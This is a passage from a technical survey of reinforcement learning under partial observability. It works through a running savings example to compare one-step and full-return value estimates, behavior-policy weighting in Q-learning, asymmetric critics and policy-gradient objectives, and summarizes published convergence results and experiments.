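With only one observation, a one-step table ranks actions by their average immediate reward alone, and raising the discount factor does not change this. At γ = 0.99, full returns are 0.79 higher for saving than for spending, but one-step learning still gives spending a value 0.60 higher than saving.

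The average reward is 1 + p for saving and 3p for spending, so the one-step table favors saving only when p is below 1/2. The full-return table favors saving until p reaches 5/6, so the two tables rank the actions differently only between these values. Even then, the higher-valued action is not necessarily the one a learner should take more often, because changing the policy also changes the weights. Multi-step returns, which count several rewards before bootstrapping, can reduce the error. In the saving example, two rewards are enough to give 3.86 and 3.76. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Loch and Singh with showing that a multi-step version of SARSA often performs very well with memoryless policies.

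A reversal can also occur when the learner has enough memory to act optimally. In the recall task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, every state looks the same, and an episode lasts three actions. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and nothing otherwise. It has a memory slot that can store its latest action. The best policy stores each action, and takes action 1 when the slot is empty, action 2 when the slot holds 1, and action 3 when the slot holds 2.

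If an agent with this policy instead begins with action 2 and stores it, the slot holds 2 and the policy takes action 3 next. The order is already wrong, so the episode earns nothing and the true value of this start is 0. But under the usual policy, a slot holding 2 nearly always means the agent has taken actions 1 and 2 in order, so the table's value for taking action 3 there is 1. One-step learning bootstraps from this value and assigns γ to starting with action 2. Starting with action 1 correctly gets γ², which is smaller. At γ = 0.5, the one-step values are 0.5 for the losing start and 0.25 for the winning one.

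Toro Icarte and colleagues call such an apparent route to reward a non-Markovian shortcut. A policy that changes as its own estimates change may never settle. In their experiment, Q-learning kept switching between the best policy and one that earned no reward.

### The two tables agree on average

Averaging each table over the policy's own actions removes the disagreement:

full returns: 0.8 × 3.86 + 0.2 × 3.76 = 3.84

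one-step: 0.8 × 3.72 + 0.2 × 4.32 = 3.84

The agreement holds in any environment with a single observation, whatever the rewards, provided that the learner samples visits in their long-run proportions. Let d(s) be the long-run share of hidden state s, R^π(s) the policy's expected reward there, and ρ the policy's average reward, so that ρ = Σ d(s) R^π(s).

The full-return value of the single observation is Σ d(s) V^π(s). Replace V^π(s) with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

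Σ d(s) V^π(s) = ρ + γ Σ d(s) P^π(s′|s) V^π(s′), summing over s and s′ on the right

where P^π(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Adding up d(s) P^π(s′|s) over s gives d(s′), because long-run shares stay the same from one step to the next. The right-hand side is therefore ρ plus γ times the quantity on the left, and that quantity must equal ρ/(1 − γ).

For the one-step value, the effective MDP has a single state, which gives an average reward of ρ and always leads back to itself. Its value satisfies V = ρ + γV, so V is again ρ/(1 − γ). In the saving example, this is 1.92/0.5 = 3.84.

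In such an environment, a learner that stores only state values therefore cannot reveal the problem, so any test comparing the two kinds of estimate has to use action values. With several observations, the same argument shows only that the two sets of state values have the same average when each observation is weighted by its share of visits. Singh and colleagues prove this for the full-return values, and the same proof works for the one-step values. Individual observations can still have different values in the two tables.

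The one-step and full-return values can differ if the learner doesn't sample visits in their long-run proportions. Suppose it samples them in their discounted proportions instead, with the process starting from rich, so that the weight on rich is 0.9. The one-step value is then 2.06/0.5 = 4.12, but the full-return value is 0.9 × 4.12 + 0.1 × 2.72 = 3.98. The argument above fails here because discounted proportions change when the process moves on by a step.

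### When the state values differ too

Singh and colleagues use an example from Sutton with six states and five observations to show that TD(0) can miss a difference between observations even when there are no actions to choose. The starting state leads with equal probability to observation A or observation B. Both lead, without a reward, to observation C, which covers two hidden states. The hidden state that follows A gives a reward of 2 on the next step, and the one that follows B gives none. Both then lead to a final state.

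If we count only the rewards from one pass through these states, with γ = 0.5, the correct value is 0.5 × 2 = 1 for A and 0 for B. The value of C is 1 because half of its visits are followed by a reward of 2. A and B both lead to C without a reward, so TD(0) gives each of them 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though only A reliably leads to a reward two steps later. The errors of −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B cancel because the learner visits A and B equally often.

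A and B each correspond to exactly one hidden state, so neither is aliased, but their values are still wrong because both updates pass through C. Aliasing at one observation can therefore distort the values of all the observations that lead to it, including those that identify the hidden state exactly. The value of C itself is correct in this example.

The two-door example from Lambrechts and colleagues has the same structure, and the error persists there even though the current observation is enough to choose the best action. The reward per step is 1 in the treasure room and 0 in the tiger room. The values below are for γ = 0.5 and an agent that always enters and starts equally often in each of the four positions.

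| Observation | Full-return value | One-step value |
|---|---|---|
| outside the treasure room | 1 | 0.5 |
| outside the tiger room | 0 | 0.5 |
| dark | 1 | 1 |

Entering either room leads to "dark", so one-step learning gives both entrances the average value of that observation. The table therefore gives an agent no reason to prefer the treasure door.

### When the learner sees the hidden state in training

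Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the full-return and one-step values the aliasing bias, and study how it affects actor-critic algorithms. In these algorithms, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the action values used to improve it. Training often takes place in a simulator, where the hidden state is available even though the finished policy will not have access to it. The critic can then store a value for each combination of hidden state, agent state and action. Lambrechts and colleagues compare such a critic, which they call asymmetric, with a symmetric one that is given only the agent state.

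In the saving example, an asymmetric critic would have four cells. One-step learning would fill them with the correct values of 4.06, 4.36, 3.06 and 1.36, because it would bootstrap from the value of the next hidden state instead of an average over different states. Averaging the four values over the hidden states, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, gives 3.86 and 3.76.

For a given policy and a limited number of updates, Lambrechts and colleagues bound the typical error of each critic, measured as the root mean square over the cells it visits. The bound for the symmetric critic goes back to Cayci, He and Srikant, and Lambrechts and colleagues correct its proof. It has four terms:

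- The first comes from the limited number of updates. It shrinks slowly, so that halving it takes sixteen times as many updates.
- The second comes from approximating the values with a linear function of chosen features. It is zero for a table, which has a separate entry for each cell, provided the allowed range of values is wide enough.
- The third comes from bootstrapping on visits whose distribution differs from that of the sampled visits. It is zero if the learner samples in long-run proportions.
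- The fourth comes from aliasing, and more updates do not reduce it.

The asymmetric critic has only the first three. For one-step learning, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a single observation, the aliasing term is

2/(1 − γ) × E[g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …]

where E stands for the expected value and gₖ is the total variation gap between beliefs and weights k steps later. With several agent states, the bound combines the expected sums for the different starting points. If the history always says no more about the hidden state than the agent state does, every gap is zero and so is the term.

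Applied to the saving example at p = 0.8, the bound is very loose. A history that begins with the current observation contains nothing else, so g₀ is 0. From the next step on, the expected gap is 0.32, and the discounted sum comes to 0.32. The factor in front is 4, and rewards that range up to 3 instead of 1 triple the result to about 3.8. That is as large as the values themselves. The actual error of the one-step table is

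√(0.8 × 0.14² + 0.2 × 0.56²) = 0.28

The belief gaps explain the actual errors. The policy earns 1.4 more per step in rich than in poor, and the belief gap is 0.2 after saving and 0.8 after spending. Multiplying the discount factor, the gap and the reward difference gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.14 for saving and 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.56 for spending, which are exactly the errors in the two cells. The bound is larger because it allows for the worst possible rewards. It also adds up the gaps at later steps, even though overestimates and underestimates at those steps cancel in this example.

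These results compare upper bounds on the error, so removing a term from one bound does not prove that the asymmetric critic's error is smaller in every environment. The two critics also have different targets, because one estimates values for hidden states and the other estimates their average for each agent state. The bounds concern the expected size of the error, and Lambrechts and colleagues leave the error's variance to future work.

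They also bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy that uses the same agent state. Seeing the hidden state in training removes two aliasing terms from this bound, one from the critic's error and one from the gap between beliefs and weights under the best policy. But another term may grow, even with tables. The actor has to fit each action's advantage (how much better it is than the policy's average) using only functions of the agent state, which is harder when the advantage varies with the hidden state. In the saving example, spending has a positive advantage in rich and a negative one in poor, but the actor can only raise or lower the probability of spending in both at once.

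The comparison with the best policy for the same agent state also does not measure how much worse the agent performs because it has too little memory. Even if an asymmetric critic evaluated every memoryless policy in the T-shaped maze correctly, the agent would still forget the color of the first square before it reached the junction. The analysis assumes the rule for updating the agent state is fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover recurrent neural networks that learn what to remember during training.

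## Reading a table learned from another policy's data

Off-policy learners such as Q-learning use data from one policy to evaluate or improve another. When one observation covers several hidden states, their tables weight those states by how often the policy that gathered the data visits each one.

### The limit of Q-learning

Singh and colleagues proved in 1994 that Q-learning on observations converges with probability one if a fixed behavior policy μ gathers the data. The limit is the solution of

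Q(o,a) = Σ w(s|o,a) [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(o′|s,a) max Q(o′,a′)]

where the sums run over hidden states s and next observations o′, the maximum runs over a′, and the weights are those of μ. The conditions are the same as for TD(0), except that the behavior policy must also give every action a positive probability in every state.

Apart from the maximum, this is the SARSA equation from the previous section. It describes the optimal action values of an effective MDP that uses the behavior policy's weights. Each cell therefore holds the best return achievable in a fictitious environment that redraws the hidden state at every step in the proportions that μ produced. The policy that Q-learning recommends would usually produce different proportions, but the equation still uses those from μ.

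Sinha and colleagues give the current form of the theorem, which replaces the observation with any agent state that the learner updates by a fixed rule. It also covers learning updates that reward randomness in the policy.

### Better data, worse policy

In the saving example, data collected with a fixed p gives average rewards of 1 + p for saving and 3p for spending. Both actions lead back to the only observation, so the best plan in the effective MDP is to repeat the action with the higher average reward forever.

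At p = 0.2, the averages are 1.2 for saving and 0.6 for spending. Saving forever is worth 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, half of which is the discounted future value, so the table converges to

save: 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4

spend: 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8

At p = 0.8, the averages are 1.8 and 2.4. Spending forever is now worth 2.4/0.5 = 4.8, and the table converges to

save: 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2

spend: 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8

A learner that acts on the first table always saves and earns 2 per step, while one that acts on the second always spends and earns 0. The policies that gathered the data for the two tables earned 0.72 and 1.92 per step, respectively, so the data from the more successful policy led to the worst policy available.

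Spending looks good only because the data-gatherer's saving keeps the environment mostly in the rich state. When the learner always spends, the environment stays in the poor state and the reward is 0. The problem gets worse as the data-gatherer approaches the best memoryless policy. At p = 0.99, the table converges to 4.96 for saving and 5.94 for spending. The learner saves only if the data come from p below 0.5.

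Neither table shows what its own policy would earn. The value of 4.8 is too high, because no policy can expect more than 4.67 from either state, even if it sees the state. The value of 2.4 is too low, because someone who interrupts the p = 0.2 run at a random moment and saves from then on can expect 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2. Choosing the table with the highest value would therefore be a mistake.

In a footnote, Singh and colleagues conjecture that Q-learning will not in general find the best deterministic memoryless policy. The saving example supports this conjecture. It has only two such policies, and learning from data collected at p = 0.8 leads to the worse one.

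### Informed data-gatherers and mixed data

The weights may also depend on the action, as they do when the policy that gathered the data observes more than the learner or when a buffer pools data from several policies. The same calculation then applies, with a separate set of weights for each action. The table below uses the weights worked out earlier for these cases.

| Source of the data | Data-gatherer's reward per step | Value of saving | Value of spending | Learned policy's reward per step |
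|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0.72 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 2 |
| p = 0.8 | 1.92 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 0 |
| Sees the state; spends when rich and saves when poor, 90% of the time | 1.90 | 3.80 | 5.40 | 0 |
| Long runs at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, pooled equally | 1.32 | 3.36 | 2.64 | 2 |
| p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 on alternate steps | 1.68 | 3.36 | 4.08 | 0 |
| p = 0.2 or p = 0.8 by coin toss at each step | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | tie |

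The data-gatherer sees the state and follows a sensible policy, but the learner cannot copy that policy because its observations don't show when to spend. The learner learns only that spending went well when the data-gatherer did it.

The last three rows use the same two policies in equal parts, so the learner's choice depends only on how the policies take turns. The learner saves if two long runs are pooled, spends if the policies alternate, and values the two actions equally if a coin toss picks the policy.

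### Why the table settles

With a visible state, the random errors in a cell's updates average zero whatever happened before. Under aliasing they don't. At p = 0.8 the reward for spending averages 2.4, but it is 3 if the previous action was saving and 0 if it was spending. Anyone who remembers the previous action can predict the error, which is +0.6 in the first case and −2.4 in the second. These errors cancel only in the long run, because saving comes before 80% of the visits and spending before 20%:

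0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 2.4 = 0

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (Chandak, Shah and colleagues, 2022) writes this predictable error as a separate term in the update and shows that its long-run average is zero. On average, the table therefore follows the same kind of path as in ordinary Q-learning. The paper describes that path with a differential equation and proves that it converges to the solution of the limit equation.

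Sinha and colleagues split the distance between the current table and its limit into three parts. The first comes from the difference between each reward and the average reward for its cell. The second comes from the difference between the value of the next agent state and the average value of the agent states that follow that cell, both taken from the limit table. In the saving example, this difference is always zero because the next observation is always the same. The first two parts shrink to zero as the observed frequencies approach their long-run values.

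The third part comes from bootstrapping on stored values that are still wrong, and it is at most γ times the largest error in the current table. Once the first two parts are small, the third therefore shrinks to about their size. Since the first two become arbitrarily small, the whole distance goes to zero.

This argument works only if the step sizes weight visits to a cell evenly. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, give an example where the hidden state alternates between −1 and +1 and the step size is zero on every second step. The learner converges, but to the values for only one of the two states. They avoid this by setting the step size to 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of visits to the cell so far, which makes each cell a plain average of its update targets.

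The problem can also arise without cycling. Suppose the learner in the saving example updates only on steps that follow saving. It always records 2 for saving and 3 for spending, so its table converges to 5 and 6 for any p between 0 and 1. The conditions in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* and in Sinha and colleagues' theorem restrict only the sums of the step sizes and let each step size depend on past agent states and actions. Read literally, they permit this learner, even though its table does not converge to the theorem's limit. The theorem needs one more condition, such as the 1994 requirement that step sizes never increase, which rules out skipping the update at one visit and then making one at the next.

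### Who proved convergence, and for which data

Accounts of the 1994 theorem disagree about which behavior policies it covers. According to *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, it assumes that the behavior policy draws each action independently, with the same probabilities for every observation. But the theorem in the 1994 text covers any fixed policy, including one that depends on the observation, as long as the policy gives every action a positive probability and makes the hidden process ergodic. Kara and Yüksel also describe it this way.

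The distinction matters because most data-gatherers respond to what they see. In the version of the saving example with a lamp, one data-gatherer saves with probability 0.2 when the lamp is lit and 0.8 when it is dark. The narrow reading would exclude it, but the theorem as written applies. The weights on rich are 0.72 when the lamp is lit and 0.11 when it is dark, and Q-learning converges to

| Observation | Value of saving | Value of spending |
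|---|---|---|
| lit | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| dark | 2.93 | 1.91 |

The learned policy spends when the lamp is lit and saves when it is dark. It earns 1.66 per step, slightly more than the data-gatherer's 1.59 but less than the 2 it would get by always saving.

In *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, Perkins and Pendrith (2002) studied whether the updates have a fixed point, a table that they leave unchanged on average. According to *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, they showed that the limit table is a fixed point for Q-learning, but not that the learner reaches it.

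Kara and Yüksel then proved convergence for a learner whose agent state is a window of recent observations and actions. Their proof allows continuous hidden states. In *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) extended the result to agent states in general, including the summaries a recurrent neural network computes. In *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*, Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) also allowed continuous observations, which the learner first sorts into a finite number of bins.

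The work on windows also showed that, in the limit, a learner with a window behaves as if it had started with the behavior policy's long-run distribution over the hidden state just before the window, then updated it by Bayes' rule using everything in the window. When the window contains only the current observation, this update gives the occupancy weights. A longer window reduces the behavior policy's influence if the recent past contains enough information about the hidden state. In the saving example, adding the last action to the window removes that influence entirely because the last action identifies the hidden state.

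Other proofs relax the assumptions about the environment and the data. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) requires only that each cell's average reward and the frequencies of its next agent states converge, again with step sizes of 1/(1 + n). The data-gatherer may see more than the learner does, so the theorem covers the informed data-gatherer in the table above. It also covers the one that alternates between two policies, because the averages converge even though the hidden state's probabilities keep cycling.

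Chandak and colleagues let the next observation depend on the entire past, but they require the policy that gathers the data to choose actions based on the learner's agent state. They also assume that the agent state, the action and the next observation determine the reward. The saving example meets this condition only if the next observation includes the reward, though the agent state can ignore it. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* mentions a further result, by Majeed and Hutter, for environments without the Markov property.

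### Updates that reward randomness

Practical algorithms often add a bonus for policies that spread their choices over several actions, in order to encourage exploration. A common choice is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The update then replaces the maximum with a smoothed version,

(1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(o′,a′)), summing over actions a′

and the learned policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β Q(o,a)). The larger β is, the closer this comes to ordinary Q-learning. Sinha and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the solution of the same effective MDP with the bonus added to its rewards.

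In the saving example with β = 1, data from p = 0.8 give values of 4.64 for saving and 5.24 for spending, including the bonus. The learned policy saves 35% of the time and earns 1.17 per step, compared with 0 for ordinary Q-learning. Data from p = 0.2 give 2.84 for saving and 2.24 for spending. That policy saves 65% of the time and earns 1.75 per step, compared with 2 for ordinary Q-learning. The bonus does not change which action has the higher value, but it reduces both the harm from misleading data and the benefit of helpful data. Random policies can also beat deterministic ones under aliasing. Sinha and colleagues count this as a major advantage of this kind of learner, but they cannot guarantee that it finds the best policy for its agent state.

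### What the experiments tested

*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* tested how much the choice of behavior policy matters, in an environment with six hidden states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Each of the two observations covers three states. Three data-gatherers differed only in how often they chose the first action, and Q-learning ran on data from each of them with 25 random seeds. The learning curves approached the limits that the theorem predicts. The discounted returns of the resulting policies, calculated from the model, were:

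| Probability of the first action at each observation | Return of the learned policy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.633 |

A search over all deterministic memoryless policies found none with a return above 2.633. The same algorithm in the same environment learned the best such policy from one data set and a policy with a return of zero from another. Data collected by choosing actions at random, a common default, led to a policy with about 40% of the best return. The experiment does not report the returns of the policies that collected the data, so it cannot show whether collecting data with a more successful policy led to a better or worse learned policy.

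The paper's main proposal is to keep a separate table for each phase of a repeating cycle. In the same environment, the best deterministic policy with a two-step cycle is worth 6.793. Data from three different data-gathering policies led to learned policies worth 6.793, 1.064 and 0.532. The first and third data-gathering policies followed the same two-step cycle, one step out of phase, so shifting the cycle by one step can change the result from the best of the three to the worst.

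In the saving example, a second table helps the learner when the data-gatherer saves with probability 0.2 on even steps and 0.8 on odd steps. With a single table, the learner always spends. With two tables, the values for even steps are 3.4 for saving and 4.0 for spending, and the values for odd steps are 3.2 for saving and 2.6 for spending. The learner therefore spends on even steps and saves on odd ones. Its rewards alternate between 3 and 1, like those of a learner that sees the hidden state.

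The 2025 experiment by Sinha and colleagues tested convergence, and the values converged to the predicted limits. It used four hidden states, two observations, 25 seeds and 100,000 steps per run, with an entropy bonus at β = 1. Sinha and colleagues also list the dependence on the behavior policy among their results. That dependence follows from the theorem, but the experiment did not test it by comparing behavior policies. It ran only one fixed policy, plus one periodic policy for the periodic version of the algorithm.

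A second behavior policy would have made little visible difference in this environment. One of the four hidden states can't be reached from the others, so in the long run it is no longer visited and its observation is no longer aliased. The bonus for randomness is also much larger than the rewards, at up to 0.69 per step compared with at most 0.06. Swapping the behavior policy's action probabilities between the two observations would change the weight on one of the states behind the other observation from 0.66 to 0.53, but the limits, which are all around 6.4, would move by only about 0.02. The 2024 experiment is therefore the one to cite as evidence that the behavior policy matters in practice.

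### When the behavior follows the table

All these theorems assume that the table does not influence the policy that gathers the data. Most Q-learners violate this assumption, because they usually take the action with the highest current value and otherwise explore. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* explicitly excludes such learners from its proof, along with SARSA when its policy changes during learning.

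In the saving example, a learner of this kind generates data that contradict its own table. Suppose it picks a random action on 40% of steps and the higher-valued one on the rest. If the table favors saving, the learner saves with probability 0.8, and data from p = 0.8 favor spending. If the table favors spending, the learner saves with probability 0.2, and data from p = 0.2 favor saving. No table with a clear preference is therefore consistent with the data it leads the learner to collect. Exploring less doesn't change this, because it moves both probabilities further from 0.5. The final table may favor either action, depending on when the run stopped.

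### Evaluating a fixed policy from other data

In Q-learning, the target policy depends on the learned values, which makes it hard to separate errors in the weights from errors due to bootstrapping. A fixed target policy makes this easier. Suppose the target policy saves with probability 0.8, and all the data come from a policy that saves with probability 0.2.

A full-return learner can correct for the actions after the first one by giving more weight to returns in which they are typical of the target policy. Each later saving action multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each later spending action multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The corrected returns average the target's state-level values, but the hidden state at the start of each return still has the data-gatherer's proportions, with a weight of 0.2 on rich:

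save: 0.2 × 4.06 + 0.8 × 3.06 = 3.26

spend: 0.2 × 4.36 + 0.8 × 1.36 = 1.96

A one-step learner can instead average the next observation's stored values, weighted by the target policy's action probabilities. The average rewards in its data are 1.2 for saving and 0.6 for spending, so the target policy appears to earn 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.08 per step. This gives the observation a value of 1.08/0.5 = 2.16, and each cell includes half of that as its future value.

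| Estimate for the target p = 0.8 | Save | Spend | Average under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full returns, data from p = 0.8 | 3.86 | 3.76 | 3.84 |
| One-step, data from p = 0.8 | 3.72 | 4.32 | 3.84 |
| Corrected full returns, data from p = 0.2 | 3.26 | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| One-step, data from p = 0.2 | 2.28 | 1.68 | 2.16 |

The drop from 3.84 to 3.00 comes from the weights alone. The weight on rich is too low by 0.6, and being in rich is worth 1.4 more than being in poor, so the value falls by 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. The value of 3.00 is still correct as the expected return for someone who takes over the p = 0.2 run at a random moment and follows the target policy from there.

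The further drop from 3.00 to 2.16 comes from bootstrapping. With corrected full returns, the wrong weights affect only the starting state, and the target policy determines what happens afterwards. One-step learning applies the wrong weights at every step, as if the hidden state were redrawn each time in the proportions of the p = 0.2 run.

The two drops are equal only because the discount factor is 0.5. The error from the starting weights is 0.84 for any discount factor, while the total error of one-step learning is 0.84/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the correct value is 192. Corrected full returns give 191.16, but one-step learning gives 108.

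Bootstrapping is not always the larger problem. With data from the target policy itself, one-step learning gets the average exactly right (second row). Fixing the weights would therefore remove the entire error of 1.68 in the average at γ = 0.5, while replacing one-step estimates with corrected full returns would remove only half of it. The individual cells need both changes, since the one-step values of saving and spending are wrong even with the right weights.

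The errors can also reverse a comparison between policies. A policy that saves with probability 0.2 has a value of 1.44 under its own weights, compared with 3.84 for the policy with p = 0.8 that gathered the data. One-step learning from those data estimates the new policy's value at 4.56, which makes it look better than the old one. Corrected full returns give 3.00, which is also much too high but ranks the two policies correctly.

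## Identifying what each learner maximizes

Suppose a learner in the saving example raises its probability of saving from 0.8 to 0.9. This lowers the value of starting rich from 4.12 to 4.08 and raises the value of starting poor from 2.72 to 2.88. With the old weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average stays at 3.84. But the new policy keeps the environment in rich 90% of the time, so its own weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and with these the average rises to 3.96.

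Changing the policy changes both the state-level values and the weights on them. When the learner sees the state, the weights do not affect the choice of policy, because a single policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues show that under aliasing, there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. Comparing policies therefore requires an objective that specifies which values count and with what weights.

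### Average reward or return from the start

One natural choice is to average the discounted values with the policy's own long-run weights. Singh and colleagues proved in 1994 that this objective is the average reward in disguise:

Σ d(o) V^π(o) = ρ/(1 − γ), summing over observations o

Here d(o) is the long-run share of steps with observation o, V^π(o) is its full-return value and ρ is the average reward. The earlier proof for a single observation carries over, because d(o) w(s|o), added up over observations, is the long-run share of s. In short, someone who drops in at a random moment of a long run can expect a reward of ρ at every step, so the expected discounted return is

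ρ + γρ + γ²ρ + … = ρ/(1 − γ)

The discount factor only multiplies this objective by a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. In the saving example, the objective is 2ρ = 8p − 4p², which peaks at p = 1, so always saving is best whatever the discount factor.

Singh and colleagues concluded that researchers should use average reward for problems with hidden states. Average reward is a single bounded number, it does not depend on the starting state if the process is ergodic, and hiding the state does not change its definition. They considered weighting observations by the probability of starting in them, but objected that this puts too much emphasis on the start of a process that never ends. They also admitted that their definition of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary, because the only reason to leave out policies with memory is the computation they require.

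The objection is not convincing when the task does end. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) argue for a start-state objective. In an episodic task, someone will run the finished policy from the start states, so its expected return from those states is what matters. A learner with the wrong weights may do worse in states that matter at the start in order to do better in states that come up often later. For tasks that don't end, Graves and colleagues also find the case for average reward compelling.

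The two objectives disagree in the saving example. The policy earns 3 − p per step in rich and p in poor. The next state is rich with probability p whatever the current one, so the expected value at the next step is 8p − 4p² from either state. Adding half of that gives

V(rich) = 3 + 3p − 2p²

V(poor) = 5p − 2p²

The slope of V(rich) is 3 − 4p, so the return from rich peaks at 4.125 when p = 0.75, compared with 4 for always saving. The slope of V(poor) is 5 − 4p, which is positive for every possible p, so a learner that starts poor should always save. If the learner starts rich with probability w, the slope of its expected return is 5 − 2w − 4p, and the best p is (5 − 2w)/4, or 1 if that exceeds 1.

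A learner that starts rich benefits from spending occasionally because the extra reward comes immediately, while the loss from being poor comes later and counts half as much. Average reward ignores the order of rewards, so it reflects only the loss.

### Small steps and full jumps

A table of full-return values can guide a learner towards higher average reward, provided that the values are of the right kind and the learner moves slowly. Jaakkola and colleagues proved this for the values described earlier, which subtract the average reward instead of discounting. Take any other memoryless policy π₁ and move a small fraction ε of the way towards it:

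π′(a|o) = (1 − ε) π(a|o) + ε π₁(a|o)

The average reward then changes by

ε Σ d(o) Σ π₁(a|o) [Q(o,a) − V(o)] + an error of order ε²

where V(o) is the average of Q(o,a) under the current policy. If π₁ picks the highest-valued action at each observation, the sum is positive unless all the actions in use are already tied for best. A small enough step therefore raises the average reward. The learner can choose the direction at each observation separately.

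The proof starts from the equation for state-level values without discounting:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) − ρ + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Subtract V(s) from both sides and average over the states and actions that the new policy produces in the long run. The rewards average ρ′, the new policy's average reward. The values of the next states have the same average as the values of the current states, because long-run shares persist from step to step, so these two terms cancel. The result is exact for a step of any size:

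ρ′ − ρ = the average of Q(s,a) − V(s) under the new policy's actions and weights

A learner cannot use this equation directly because the new policy's weights are unknown. But in each hidden state, the action values average to V(s) under the old policy, so only the change in policy, which is of size ε, contributes to the equation's average. The weights also change by at most a constant times ε, so using the old weights instead of the new ones causes an error of order ε².

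At p = 0.8, the average-adjusted values in the saving example are 0.16 for saving and −0.64 for spending, a difference of 0.80. Multiplying that difference by a 0.1 increase in p gives an estimated gain of 0.08 in average reward. The actual gain is 0.06, from 1.92 to 1.98. The shortfall of 0.02 is twice the square of the increase in p.

With larger steps, the error can outweigh the gain. In the earlier environment, where each of two states rewards a different action with R and punishes the other with −R, a policy that picks action A with probability q earns an average of −R(1 − 2q)² per step. At q = 0.4 and R = 1, that is −0.04, and the value of A is 0.80 higher than that of the other action. Moving a sixth of the way towards always picking A gives q = 0.5 and an average reward of 0, the best possible. Moving more than a third of the way gives a lower average reward than not moving, and moving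 all the way gives −1. Under full observation, however, switching to the highest-valued action in every state never lowers the value of any state. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute the difference to the weights, since the table shows what the better action would gain if the weights stayed fixed, and a large step changes them.

Discounted values add a second problem. At p = 0.9 in the saving example, the discounted full-return values are 3.94 for saving and 4.14 for spending. If a learner switches entirely to spending because of this 0.20 difference, its average reward drops from 1.98 to 0. Even a small step towards spending lowers the average reward, so the theorem does not apply to these values. A small step does raise the return from rich, from 4.08 at p = 0.9 to 4.105 at p = 0.85, but always spending lowers it to 3.

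Even with the right values, small steps guarantee only a local maximum. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran a learner with exact values and small steps on a variant of their recall task. It settled on a suboptimal policy even though its memory was large enough for the best one. Larger memories solved the problem in that task, but they are not guaranteed to do so in general.

Williams and Singh (1998) gave the algorithm its first experimental test, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. Their version updated the policy after every step, gradually discounted old experience and kept every action's probability at 0.02 or more. They used four problems:

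| Problem | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Learned random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two aliased states with rewards of +1 and −1 | −1 | close to 0 |
| Five-way version of scissors–paper–stone against an opponent that exploits habits | −1 | close to 0 |
| Grid with 11 states and 6 observations | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Assigning jobs to three servers, share of jobs placed | 87% | 95% |

In the first two problems, 0 is the best that any memoryless policy can guarantee. In the grid, the learned policy doubled the deterministic result but was still far from the 0.12 that an algorithm with memory had reached. Williams and Singh reported single runs, which they described as representative of repeated ones.

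### Policy gradients and their weights

Many current algorithms take small steps by following a gradient, which is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters θ raises an objective fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives the gradient in the form

Σ m(s) Σ [∂π(a|s)/∂θ] Q^π(s,a), summing over states s and actions a

The inner sum depends only on what happens from s onwards, while the weights m(s) depend on the objective. For the return from a start state, m(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, which is the discounted weight defined earlier divided by 1 − γ.

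For average reward, m(s) is the long-run share of visits to s, and the values must be average-adjusted. This again gives the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues.

The saving example has a single parameter, p, so the inner sum is just the value of saving minus the value of spending. Saving earns 1 less than spending in rich and 1 more in poor. It also leads to a state worth 3 − 2p more, half of which counts. The differences are therefore

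rich: −1 + 1.5 − p = 0.5 − p

poor: 1 + 1.5 − p = 2.5 − p

Starting from rich, the discounted visits are 1 + p for rich and 1 − p for poor. The gradient is

(1 + p)(0.5 − p) + (1 − p)(2.5 − p) = 3 − 4p

which is the slope of V(rich) found above.

Following this formula requires a learner to shrink its updates by another factor of γ at each step of an episode. At γ = 0.5, the tenth step would count for 1/512 of the first, which wastes most of the data. Many algorithms leave this factor out. They still use discounted values, but they give every step the same weight. In the saving example, this means long-run weights of p and 1 − p, and the update becomes

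p(0.5 − p) + (1 − p)(2.5 − p) = 2.5 − 3p

It is zero at p = 5/6 (about 0.833), where the two actions have equal discounted full-return values. This policy is neither the best from rich nor the one with the highest average reward.

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) ask whether updates of this kind follow the gradient of some other objective. They prove that on-policy updates summed over an episode need not be the gradient of any function. They also construct an example in which exact updates push the policy towards the worst possible one, by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. Their survey of the literature found misstatements about these methods even in highly cited papers.

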